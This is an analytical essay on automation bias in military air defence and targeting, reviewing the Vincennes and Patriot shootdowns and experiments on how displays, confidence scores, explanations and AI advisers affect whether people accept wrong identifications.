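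The officers who reviewed the case disagreed about whether the right data would have saved the airliner. Fogarty thought the captain might not have fired if he had relied on Aegis alone. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought the last report of a descent may have been pivotal. Crowe doubted it, because an unidentified aircraft had left a military airfield during a battle, was heading for the ship and did not answer warnings. He thought the captain had to treat it as hostile whether or not anyone called it an F-14. Crowe had some stake in the question, because he had given the Pentagon's first account of the incident. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, he had described the airliner as diving, flying faster than it really was and outside its usual corridor.

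The frigate Sides, 18 miles away, provides a partial comparison. Two of its crew judged from the transponder code that the aircraft was a regular Iranian passenger flight. They said they told an officer, but the officer did not remember hearing it. The captain of the Sides decided that the aircraft was no threat, partly because of how far from his ship it would pass and because F-14s had limited ability to attack ships. He too may therefore have reached the right decision without identifying an airliner. The Sides, unlike the Vincennes, was also not fighting off boats.

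*Machine Failing* (2024) treats the Vincennes as a case of flawed acquisition and software development, which it says explanations based on crew error overlook. The inquiry partly supports this reading. Fogarty recommended that the Navy consider showing altitude on the large screen and find a way to make the identification device follow a selected track. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci promised psychological testing for Aegis operators and changes to the displays, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. But poor design does not explain everything, because the adviser could have checked the altitude by glancing at his own console.

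The airliner's crew had little chance to correct the mistake. The Vincennes broadcast warnings on a military and an international distress frequency, but they did not make clear which aircraft the ship was addressing, and one called the aircraft an "Iranian F-14". Fogarty thought the pilot was probably not listening, because he was busy with the climb and had to talk to two air traffic control centres. Obeying a warning could also be dangerous. A month earlier, a British Airways flight had turned as the USS Halyburton directed and nearly hit another civilian aircraft.

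### The British Tornado

Patriot is a ground-based system that can fire at aircraft and incoming missiles. In 2003 its task was to stop Iraqi ballistic missiles, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Department of Defense. Patriot had no general air-defence role, but its crews could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's emissions.

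The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry into a Patriot crew's shooting down of a Royal Air Force Tornado on 22 March 2003. The aircraft was returning from Iraq and had just begun its descent towards a base in Kuwait when the crew's screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The system sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and received no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide and launched a missile, which killed both airmen instantly.

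The Patriot system itself mislabeled the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. Patriot classified missiles by their flight profile and other features, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria were broad enough to cover the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and the descending Tornado met them. The British board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and reflected the known threat from Iraq. The crew saw only the resulting symbol, which did not show how loose the match was.

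An encrypted IFF reply would have prevented the classification, but the Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely in its power supply, that the cockpit display did not show. There was a procedure for returning with a failed transponder, but the airmen could use it only if they knew about the failure. The battery had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery. The board thought this might have made it harder to get the codes. The limited communications also left the crew without a wider view of the airspace, which would probably have helped them recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

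Patriot crews had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They had practised recognising generic threats but not false alarms. According to the board, if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the crew believed a missile was about to hit them and would have found it hard to justify waiting.

US Central Command also investigated. DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a story from the US military's media service, reports that the investigators traced the misidentification to the failed transponder and found that the crew had followed existing rules. The British board listed the transponder as one of eight contributory factors and the rules of engagement as another. The two findings are compatible, since a crew can follow inadequate rules correctly. The British finding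 is more useful for preventing a repeat, because a better transponder would not change the broad criteria or the training.

### The F/A-18 and the F-16

The Army asked John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, to study the shootdowns. He had worked on Patriot on and off since the late 1970s. Hawley explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that Patriot needs an operator's approval for each shot in semi-automatic mode but not in automatic mode.

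After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. They left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby so it could not fire. Then electromagnetic interference between radars produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare for a possible shot. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired and destroyed an American F/A-18. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* names the pilot who died as Lieutenant Nathan White.

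The tactical director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure. The commanders' precaution had made this mistake more dangerous because it turned an order that sounds like preparation into the last human decision before a launch.

An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director because it believed there was enough evidence after the launch to abort the missile in flight. Hawley considered this hindsight bias. He argued that the crews in both shootdowns had done what the Army trained them to do.

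In the third incident, a Patriot battery mistakenly tracked an American F-16, which bombed a radar in response, according to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*. The pilot had mistaken the battery for an enemy missile site. Like the Tornado's crew, the soldiers at the battery were in danger because someone else had misread a signal.

### Automatic operation and rare targets

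The Defense Science Board reviewed all three incidents and found problems beyond the individual crews. The encrypted IFF mode had performed poorly in many training exercises before the war, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Data links between Patriot and other air-defence systems were so weak that a battery could be "very much alone". The board also criticised Patriot's largely automatic operation, which would suit a heavy missile attack, but in 30 days of war Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

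These figures illustrate the base-rate problem. Hawley counts 11 engagements, two of which destroyed friendly aircraft, so 18% were wrong. Yet two wrong engagements in 41,000 sorties is only about one in 20,500. The number of sorties is a rough denominator, since some aircraft never came near a Patriot battery and others passed several. Crews would have had good reason to believe a missile symbol during a mass attack, but they had much less reason to in Iraq, and their training had not prepared them for the difference.

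Part of the mismatch came from the system's origins. An engineer at the main contractor told Hawley that the logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, where there is more traffic and more chance of misidentifying it. Its automatic mode gave operators few points at which they could influence an engagement, other than by stopping it. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it instructed crews not to use automatic mode.

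That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to control each step of an interception. Hawley believes the Army came home overconfident. In 1992 he wrote a paper on the risks of automated air defence and unsuccessfully urged caution about automatic mode. Twelve years later, after the shootdowns, a general asked how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley judged that the Army had trusted the system naively, had not prepared crews to oversee it, and had not accepted that supervising a nearly autonomous weapon is a different job from controlling one by hand.

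Hawley knew the system very well, but he was also judging accidents that seemed to confirm his own warnings. He traces both shootdowns to the Army's reliance on automatic mode, which explains the F/A-18 shootdown better than the Tornado one. In the Ministry of Defence account, the Patriot crew had a minute to decide and launched the missile themselves. If so, requiring the crew to approve every shot would probably not have saved the Tornado, because they would still have seen the same symbol, received no reply and had the same training.

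The Defense Science Board recommended more operator involvement and control, with changes to software, displays and training to match. Patriot probably intercepted all nine of the ballistic missiles it engaged, and none of them caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. More operator involvement could weaken that defense, because an extra check that would protect a passing aircraft could delay firing at a real missile until it is too late. Better data links and tighter classification criteria avoid much of this conflict because they give the crew better information without taking up its time.

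### Army and Navy practice

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares how the US Army runs Patriot and the US Navy runs Aegis to examine how organisations influence automation bias. According to its summary, organisations can use the same technology differently because of their doctrine, training and certification, and choices in any of these areas can build in automation bias. Efforts to reduce the bias can succeed, but accidents remain possible.

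The Patriot inquiries support the point about training, since the Army had taught its crews to trust the software. The Vincennes is a warning against assuming that more manual control is enough. Only the captain and one other officer could authorise a launch, and the captain had to turn a key. A missile operator asked 23 times for permission to assign a guidance radar to the target, while the officer who had to grant it repeatedly pressed the wrong buttons. The launch took many manual steps, but none required anyone to check the aircraft's altitude.

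A comparison between the services also has to account for their different tasks. Patriot crews faced ballistic missiles that left little time for a person to intervene, while the Vincennes tracked an aircraft for several minutes. Both services have had too few accidents for anyone to determine from shootdowns alone how much of the difference comes from training and how much from the threat.

### How often crews make such mistakes

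Investigators can establish how an error happened, sometimes to the second, but not how often such errors happen. Because they investigate only when something has gone wrong, they do not study the crew that doubted a label, checked it and held fire, or the crew that approved a correct label without reading it. An organisation that looked only at accidents could conclude that crews usually trust their systems too much, even if crews elsewhere were rejecting good advice every day.

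The Vincennes inquiry reports that American ships in the region challenged aircraft by radio 150 times between 2 June and 2 July 1988. The aircraft was Iranian and military in 125 cases and commercial in two. A crew with that experience had some reason to expect that an aircraft suspicious enough to challenge would be military. But ships chose which aircraft to challenge, and at least 1,775 commercial flights passed through Oman's control centre in a single week that July, so the same expectation was badly wrong for air traffic as a whole.

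Recorded data are very important in these investigations because honest witnesses can agree on an event that did not happen. Three other members of the Vincennes's crew supported the coordinator's belief that the airliner was descending, though the reviewers could not tell whether they had reached it independently. Without the tapes, investigators would have had consistent testimony that the aircraft was diving, similar to the Pentagon's first account. Near misses could help show how common such errors are, but they are rarely recorded as well. For the 1991 Gulf War, Hawley could cite only anecdotes of Patriot crews who had nearly shot down friendly aircraft.

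## Experiments on displays, confidence scores and explanations

After the Vincennes accident, Fogarty recommended that the Navy consider showing altitude on the large screens. Nobody can know whether this would have saved the airliner, but researchers can test how displays affect decisions by giving similar people the same advice in different forms and comparing how they use it. The results are mixed, partly because a display can make people faster or more trusting without making them better at catching mistakes.

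### Cummings's Tomahawk experiments

In the early 2000s the US Navy was developing the Tactical Tomahawk, a cruise missile that a controller could redirect in flight. A single strike could involve up to 128 missiles. If a new target appeared, such as an air-defence launcher that had just begun transmitting, the controller would have to choose which missile to divert.

Mary Cummings, an engineer then at MIT, studied how to design the controller's display. In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, she and Guerlain divided the choice of missile into two steps. Finding the missiles with enough fuel and the right warhead follows fixed rules, so they gave that step to the computer. Picking the best of those missiles takes judgement, and they ran an experiment to test whether a computer's recommendation would help.

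One experiment compared two interfaces, labelled levels 1 and 2 on a ten-level scale of automation. At level 1 the computer gives no help with the choice, and at level 10 it decides everything. Both interfaces were printed sheets with a grid of missiles and targets that showed how much time remained to divert each candidate missile. The level 2 sheet also had a circle beside each candidate, which was darker if an algorithm rated the missile a better fit.

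The participants were 64 undergraduates who had about 90 minutes of training and passed a quiz on reading the grid. Each made one decision with the recommendation and one without. For half of them, the recommendation was wrong because the algorithm could not take into account intelligence they had received. For example, an intelligence agency might expect another target to appear soon, which would be a reason to hold back a particular missile.

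Students decided significantly faster with the recommendation, but they were no more accurate overall. They gave more wrong answers when the recommendation was wrong than when it was right. They took about as long in both cases, although one might expect people who noticed a conflict to slow down.

Cummings and Guerlain acknowledged that the accuracy result does not establish cause and effect. The students with a wrong recommendation had an extra piece of intelligence to weigh, which may have made their task harder regardless of the recommendation. Based on the result, Cummings and Guerlain still decided, as a precaution, that the next prototype would find the candidate missiles automatically but not recommend any of them.

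Studies of pilots have found similar effects. Cummings and Guerlain describe an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder on icing in flight. Pilots who had a computer's advice did better than unaided pilots when the advice was right and worse when it was wrong. Sarter and Schroeder recommended displays that present information instead of telling pilots what to do, unless the advice is perfectly reliable. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, recount a 1992 simulation of an engine fire. When an automated checklist wrongly told pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire, 75% did so, compared with 25% of those using a traditional checklist.

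Forty-two Navy participants tested the later Tomahawk prototype, which had two screens. Experimenters used a chat window to ask them questions such as how many targets the missiles had destroyed so far. The experimenters repeatedly said that these questions were the least important task, but *The Need for Command and Control Instant Message Adaptive Interfaces* (Cummings, 2004) reports that many participants answered every one before turning to an urgent retargeting problem. Those who were still answering ten seconds after a retargeting alert had lower overall scores (a correlation of −0.29), though Cummings had not planned this analysis and called it exploratory. Adding to a display may not improve it, because each addition competes for the operator's attention.

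### The agent transparency model

Designers who want software to give recommendations can also show operators more of the basis for them. In 2014, Jessie Chen and colleagues published the most influential military framework for doing this, the situation-awareness-based agent transparency model. An agent here is software that can plan or act without step-by-step instructions. The model adapts Endsley's three levels of situation awareness to describe what an operator should know about the agent.

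Suppose an agent recommends sending an unmanned boat to inspect a ship. At level 1, the display shows what the agent is doing, such as planning to send boat 2. At level 2, it gives the reason, which is that boat 2 is the nearest one with enough fuel. At level 3, it shows what the agent expects, such as an arrival in 12 minutes, and how uncertain that estimate is, since the data on currents are old.

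Knowing a system's reasoning helps an operator mainly when something changes. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's defence science agency, gives the example of a robot that combines satellite images with readings from ground sensors. An operator who knows this can take over after learning that someone has compromised the sensors.

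In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) tested the model on a simulated task in which participants managed several unmanned vehicles of different types. For each mission, an agent offered a top plan and a backup. Each participant completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. In three of every eight missions, the top plan was wrong because the agent lacked outside information such as the commander's intent. Performance, trust and usability ratings rose with transparency, but workload and response time did not.

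This result is encouraging because earlier research had found that transparency required extra time and effort. But a participant who accepted the top plan every time would have been right in five of the eight missions (62.5%) without reading anything. A display that only makes the agent more persuasive will increase correct acceptances (taking a good plan) and reduce correct rejections (refusing a bad one), so experimenters need to count the two separately as well as measuring overall performance.

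Other tests of the model gave less consistent results. Bhaskara compared five studies, including the one by Mercado and colleagues. Showing the agent's reasoning generally improved performance, but in some studies adding further information made it worse. In the only study that measured situation awareness, showing reasoning and predictions improved it, but adding uncertainty information removed the benefit. In one experiment trust rose only when uncertainty information was shown, while in another it rose with reasoning but not with uncertainty.

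These studies therefore support showing operators why an agent recommends something, at least in moderation. They give designers much less guidance on displaying uncertainty, possibly because an operator who reads a statement such as "arrival time uncertain" knows to be careful but not what to check.

### Calibrated confidence scores

A confidence score is a more compact way to show uncertainty. A calibrated score should help people decide when to rely on the system. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*

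The experiments used American crowd workers and two civilian tasks. In one, 150 people saw a forecast of rain and rated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. In the other, 175 people acted as loan officers. They first judged an application themselves, then saw the predicted chance of repayment and could change their minds. Different groups saw raw scores, calibrated scores or other versions of the scores.

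Calibration alone made almost no difference to how closely people's decisions followed the scores. However, the raw scores were not very bad to begin with. On average they differed from the true frequencies by about nine percentage points for rain and six for loans, and calibration reduced both gaps to under one point. Most people would probably not act differently on a score of 78% than on one of 84%. Calibration could matter more for a system that is badly overconfident.

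Nizri and colleagues then adjusted the calibrated scores for the way people perceive probabilities. According to prospect theory, a theory of how people make risky choices, they treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher. A standard formula for the perceived probability is

*w*(*p*) = *p*^γ / (*p*^γ + (1 − *p*)^γ)^(1/γ),

where *p* is the stated probability and γ, which the researchers set at 0.71 for Americans, controls the size of the distortion. By this formula, people respond to a stated 87% as if it were about 75%. To make them respond as if it were 87%, a display would have to show about 95.5%.

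Participants' decisions followed the model's predictions significantly more closely with adjusted scores than with calibrated scores alone. Closer agreement is only desirable to the extent that the model is right. Participants' trust ratings hardly differed between the versions, apart from one with random outcomes. A survey of operators' trust in a system could therefore miss a change in how closely they follow it.

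The adjustment would be risky on a weapon display. A legal adviser, or a commander who heard the score in a briefing, could take 95.5% literally and expect between four and five errors in 100 such targets, when the true number is 13. If operators discount high scores, training them to interpret the true score correctly seems safer than showing them a false one.

In a 2022 study that Nizri and colleagues review, people's trust in a model depended more on its stated accuracy and the accuracy they observed for themselves than on its confidence scores, which had little effect.

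### Telling people about a model's limits

Designers can also warn people in advance where a system fails. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tested this with 418 members of the British public, who judged an AI system's assessments of skin lesions. For each of 15 cases, participants saw a melanoma score, a reliability score, and a map of the parts of the image that had most influenced the result. The reliability score measured how closely the case resembled the model's training data. The two scores sometimes conflicted, for example when a melanoma score of 98 appeared beside a reliability score of 11.

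Each participant received one of five introductions. One contained no example predictions, three contained examples of confident or unconfident predictions, and the last also showed that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could greatly change the result.

Only the introduction that showed this weakness had a reliable effect. It changed how people judged individual cases compared with the introduction without examples, though not on every measure of calibration. It had no lasting effect on a general trust questionnaire after the researchers controlled for participants' backgrounds. Whether the examples were confident or unconfident made no difference.

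Trust did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases either, which is less surprising given that participants did not learn which predictions were correct. Analysts working on targeting may also review one case after another without finding out the answers. But the task was otherwise far from combat, since the participants were not specialists and did not have to act on their judgements. They also barely distinguished between trusting a prediction and thinking it accurate, so the study cannot show whether the warning would have led them to reject more wrong advice.

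### The CRiDiT testbed

A warning given once, before the work starts, cannot respond to what a person does later. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, built a chatbot that estimates during use whether a person trusts it too much or too little. It calculates a gap,

Δ = *H* − *M*,

where *H* is an estimate of the person's trust and *M* an estimate of the machine's trustworthiness, both between 0 and 1. *H* depends mostly on whether the person accepts the chatbot's answers, and partly on their ratings. If Δ rises above a threshold, the software classifies the person as over-trusting and displays a warning: "Please verify the output carefully. The system can make mistakes." If Δ falls as far below zero, it encourages the person to rely on the system.

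In one session, a participant working on a legal task had a trust score of 0.876, while the machine's score was 0.730. The gap of 0.146 exceeded the 0.06 threshold for legal work. A researcher then introduced a flaw, which reduced the machine's score to 0.492 and widened the gap to 0.384. After the participant saw the flawed answer, the trust score fell to 0.650, which was still too high by the testbed's standard.

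Fifteen people, some with professional experience, used the chatbot for hiring, financial or legal tasks. The gap was large enough to trigger a response at 103 of the 144 recorded steps. In 21 of the 26 cases of over-trust where only the warning appeared, the trust score stayed the same. Participants saw a message on most steps, so they may have learned to ignore the messages.

The testbed also shows how hard *M* is to measure. The researchers set the starting value of *M* at 0.925, the underlying model's score on a general knowledge test. Participants began with an average trust score of 0.658, so the software classified all 15 as under-trusting before they had seen any answers.

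After that, *M* changed only when a hidden researcher recorded a flaw or an improvement. Correcting the chatbot's answer narrowed the gap in all six cases of over-trust, while adding explanatory detail narrowed it in only one of four. But the researchers counted each correction as evidence in the machine's favour, which raised *M* and accounted for much of the narrowing. In three of the six cases, the person's trust rose too. Ding and colleagues present the study as a test of their software, not its users, and they did not assign the interventions at random.

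A version for targeting would need a substitute for the hidden researcher. If the software could reliably tell that a particular label was wrong, it could correct the label. A more realistic version would lower *M* when it detected conditions that often lead to errors, such as jamming or terrain unlike the training images.

These three recent experiments did not include soldiers or combat tasks. Military modellers sometimes assume the effects that such experiments are meant to test. In *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, Maathuis and Cools (2025) simulated an operator and an AI adviser weighing civilian harm against military advantage. They set the quality of the adviser's explanations at 0.75 and wrote equations in which better explanations help both the operator and the adviser learn. The simulation had no human participants, so it cannot show whether real officers would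 learn from the explanations.

### A target card with a bare score

In this illustration with invented numbers, an analyst receives a card with a satellite image of a vehicle, the words "Rocket launcher, 87%", and buttons to approve or reject it. The table shows how a designer might change the card.

| Part of the card | Original | Redesigned | Experimental support |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Score** | "87%" | "In tests in similar terrain, 87 of 100 vehicles with this score were launchers" | Weak. Calibration alone barely changed decisions in the study by Nizri and colleagues |
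| **Age of the image** | Not shown | "Taken 6 days ago" | None of these experiments varied it |
| **Sources** | Not shown | "3 reports from 1 independent source" | None of these experiments varied it |
| **Evidence against the label** | Not shown | "Check for: no launch rails, civilian cargo, empty site in a newer image" | Indirect. Ventura and colleagues found that disclosing a weakness affected judgements of individual cases |

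The new wording relates the score to test conditions, but the analyst still has to account for how common launchers are in this area.

The case for showing the image's age rests on logic, since a label can be right when a satellite takes the picture and wrong a week later. Suppose that half of all launchers leave a site within three days, and half of the rest within the next three. After six days, the chance that a launcher is still there is 87% × 25%, or about 22%. The score stays at 87% because it only concerns what is in the image. (An outdated image reportedly figured in the American strike at Minab in Iran.)

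The number of independent sources matters for a similar reason. The odds that a vehicle scored 87% is a launcher are 87 to 13, or about 6.7 to 1. If a separate source reports a launcher, and such a report is four times as likely when a launcher is present as when it is absent, the odds rise to about 27 to 1, a probability of 96%. If the second report only repeats what someone saw in the same image, the probability stays at 87%. An analyst who sees "3 reports" without the note on independence could easily become too confident.

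The list of evidence against the label gives the analyst something specific to look for. Without it, the analyst can only judge whether the label seems plausible, which was Bainbridge's objection to this kind of monitoring. The list resembles what Jovchevski and colleagues call defeaters, signals that alert a user to possible error and require them to consult other indicators. They propose defeaters on philosophical grounds and do not report testing them on a targeting display.

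The card could also hide the label and score until the analyst has recorded what the vehicle appears to be. This change has better support than any in the table. Ventura and colleagues cite evidence that people rely less on wrong advice if they have to commit to their own judgement before seeing it, even when explanations are available. Hiding the label and score at first also fits the US Air Force's advice that software should criticise a plan after a person has made it. However, it takes longer, and a commander who bought the software for speed may not accept the delay.

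The redesigned card has more to read, and the chat window in Cummings's simulation suggests that this is a drawback. A designer could shorten the card by showing the image's age only when it exceeds a limit, but analysts might then assume that an image with no age shown is recent.

### Explanations that make wrong advice convincing

Extra information may also make a wrong label more convincing. Jovchevski and colleagues report that explanations do not systematically stop people from accepting wrong suggestions, and that they sometimes made this automation bias worse, as in a 2023 study by Vered and colleagues. Earlier research had also found that explanations tend to reinforce trust. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, among other works, for the view that too much trust is a main cause of automation bias. If so, an explanation that raises trust whether or not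 the advice is right could make the bias worse.

Average accuracy can conceal this harm. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 870 are right, and that an explanation makes operators more willing to approve both kinds. (These numbers are also invented.)

| | Right recommendations approved | Wrong recommendations approved | Correct decisions overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Without explanation** | 783 of 870 (90%) | 78 of 130 (60%) | 835 |
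| **With explanation** | 853 of 870 (98%) | 104 of 130 (80%) | 879 |

The explanation would have led operators to approve 26 more wrong targets, but an experimenter who reported only correct decisions would still conclude that it had helped.

The objection is strongest against explanations that give only reasons for a recommendation. A note that an image is six days old gives the analyst a reason to doubt the label, so it should be less likely to have this effect. But the redesigned card could still mislead, because an orderly list of sources and checks may look like proof that somebody has done the checking, and an analyst may read "no newer image available" as if a newer image had confirmed the label.

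Whether a change to the display helps depends on why a person follows wrong advice. Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak automation bias, in which people do not look at available evidence against the advice, from strong automation bias, in which they see the evidence and follow the advice anyway. Putting the image's age next to the score could help with the weak form. It would do little for an analyst who sees the date and assumes that the software has already allowed for it. That analyst would need the card to state that the score ignores the image's age.

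A trial of the card should therefore include wrong labels, including some for which every line on the card looks reassuring, because operators will meet such cases in the field. It should count wrong approvals separately from needless rejections. Organisational measures may also help. In experiments that Jovchevski and colleagues describe, people made fewer errors of commission and omission when they were accountable for their accuracy or overall performance.

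All of this takes time, and Jovchevski and colleagues recommend their tools for tasks without severe time pressure, which could include reviewing a target list a day before a strike. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute, which was not enough time to look for a newer image or a second source.

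## Experiments on following wrong advice about who is an enemy

An experimenter can count wrong approvals separately from needless rejections only if the task has a known right answer. Three studies have used such tasks to examine how people tell enemies from friends or civilians. In each, participants made a first judgement, received advice that was often wrong, and could then change their answer. In one study people gave in to a machine in most disagreements, while in another they followed its wrong advice in less than a tenth of rounds. Much of this difference arises because the first figure is a share of disagreements and the second is a share of rounds.

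### A robot that gave random advice

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) put participants in charge of a simulated armed drone. At each of 12 destinations, a participant saw eight aerial photographs of buildings for 0.65 seconds each. Four were marked with a checkmark for enemies and four with a tilde (~) for civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say which symbol it had carried. After a robot gave its opinion, the participant judged the photograph again and then chose whether to fire a missile.

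The robot did not analyse the images, and it disagreed with the participant in half of the trials, whether or not the participant was right. The researchers had it say that it could process such images but might make mistakes, and they never told participants which answers were correct. To make participants take the task seriously, the researchers showed them pictures of children and of damage from a drone strike. They also explained that sparing enemies would lead to civilian deaths, so never firing was not a safe choice.

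In the first experiment, 135 students worked with a life-sized humanoid robot, which was either in the room or projected on a screen. In the second, 423 American adults worked online with an animated version of the robot or one of two plainer machines.

| | Laboratory | Online |
|---|---|---|
| **First judgement correct** | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| **Judgement reversed when the robot agreed** | 1.2% | 2.2% |
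| **Judgement reversed when the robot disagreed** | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| **Final judgement correct when the robot disagreed** | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The last online figure is worse than guessing because a robot that disagrees at random with someone who is usually right will usually be wrong. If a person is right 65% of the time, the robot is wrong in 65% of the trials where it contradicts them, and a person who always gave in would be right in only 35% of those trials.

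The drop of about 20 percentage points applies only to trials in which the robot disagreed. Over all trials, accuracy fell by about nine points in the laboratory and 12 online.

If students in the laboratory were as accurate at first in these trials as in the others, the figures also imply that they reversed about 53% of their right judgements and 72% of their wrong ones, so they had some sense of when they were wrong. The same calculation for the online experiment gives 70% of right judgements and 62% of wrong ones. This conflicts with the paper's finding that people in both experiments were less likely to reverse a right judgement than a wrong one, so the online estimate is less reliable.

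### Whether it was reasonable to give in

Suppose a person is right with probability *q* and an independent adviser with probability *r*. If they disagree about a question with two possible answers, the chance that the adviser is right is

*r*(1 − *q*) / (*r*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *r*)).

This is more than half whenever *r* is greater than *q*. A student who was right 72% of the time and believed that the robot was right 90% of the time would expect the robot to be right in 78% of their disagreements. That student should therefore have given in every time they disagreed. The robot was guessing, so it was actually right in 28% of the disagreements.

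Online participants thought the robot was better at the task than they were, rating its ability at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85. Given that belief, changing their answers made sense. Their mistake was to base the belief on only the robot's description of itself and one practice trial, in which the researchers had programmed it to agree with them.

Holbrook and colleagues point out that participants might have inferred that the robot was faulty because it disagreed with them so often. But 12 trials provide little evidence of that, since a robot that was right nine times in ten would still disagree with about one student in six at least six times.

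These participants had also recorded their own judgement before they heard the robot's, which is the safeguard with the best support in the experiments on displays. They still reversed most of the judgements that the robot disputed. Recording a judgement first probably helps less when people cannot recheck what they saw, and here the symbols had already disappeared.

The robot's appearance made little difference. Students reversed their judgements no more often when the robot was physically present. Online, people reversed 67.9% of disputed judgements with the talking humanoid and 65.1% with a machine that showed its verdict in a text box. A weapon display without a face or voice could therefore influence people about as much.

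When the advice contradicted them, participants were less likely to reverse a judgement that they were looking at civilians than one that they were looking at enemies. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people may be harder to persuade to harm someone than to hold back. This tendency protected civilians only partially, and the participants had just seen pictures of children and knew that their own choice would fire the missile.

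A UC Merced press release, *Study* (2024), reported that about two-thirds of people let a robot change their minds. The paper's figure is a share of disagreements rather than of people, so it does not show that a third of participants resisted throughout. Holbrook and colleagues also write that their task "bears no resemblance to real-world military threat-detection procedures", and they recommend repeating the work with soldiers and police. They did not include a human adviser. People might have given in just as often to a confident stranger, in which case the result would be little evidence about machines in particular.

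### Aircraft identification in nine countries

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) compared human and AI advisers by surveying about 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The samples represented each country's adult population, except in Russia and China, where they covered only people in cities.

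Participants used a guide to features such as wing and tail shape to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They first practised on five aircraft, with immediate feedback and no time limit. Ten real rounds followed, five easy and five hard, in which they had ten or seven seconds to answer and part of the aircraft was hidden. After answering, most participants received a recommendation from either a human analyst or an AI algorithm and could keep or change their answer. In about one round in nine, they received no advice and could not change their answer.

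The descriptions of the two advisers used the same wording. Either adviser might have "undergone extensive testing and training" or might still be in training. The recommendation was right or wrong at random in both cases.

People switched most often for the human analyst when the adviser had been through extensive testing, but more often for the AI when the adviser was still in training. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people expect even an unfinished algorithm to do better than an untrained person.

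Horowitz and Kahn's main result is that the chance of switching in the AI rounds varied with what people already knew about AI. They measured this knowledge with an index that combined a short quiz, questions about how much people had heard about AI, and questions about programming and the use of AI products. The estimated chance of switching was 20% for people at the bottom of the index, rose to a peak of 25%, and then fell to 16% for people at the top. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge of a subject overestimate how well they understand it. They interpret the result to mean that people who know nothing about AI avoid it, people who know a little rely on it too much, and people who know a lot use it appropriately.

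However, the curve counts all switches, whether right or wrong. Since the advice was right half the time, it should have contradicted the first answer in about half of all rounds, however skilled the participant was. A switching rate of 25% means that people switched in about half of those disagreements. Whether that is too often depends on how good their own answers were, and most people were bad at the task. They averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, when guessing would give 2.5. Someone who is guessing does no worse on average by following an adviser who is also guessing.

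Given this, some of the behaviour looks sensible. People who got every practice aircraft wrong switched in over 25% of rounds with AI advice, compared with 18% for those who got them all right.

An analysis in the appendix comes closer to measuring error because it covers switches from a wrong answer to a right one or the reverse. Among people with low practice scores, the share of these switches that improved the answer rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased. This supports the idea that knowledge helps people judge when to follow advice. But few people scored near the top of the AI background index. Three-quarters of the sample scored below about 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only 25 people answered both quiz questions fully correctly. Much more data therefore supports the rise at the low end of the curve than the fall at the high end.

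### West Point cadets and civilians

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same aircraft task to 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point, which allowed a rare direct comparison between future officers and civilians. The civilians were 702 people from the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

They counted errors only in the easy rounds with an AI adviser, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice against the guide. In the hard rounds, one identifying feature was completely hidden, so even a careful person might not have been able to tell who was right.

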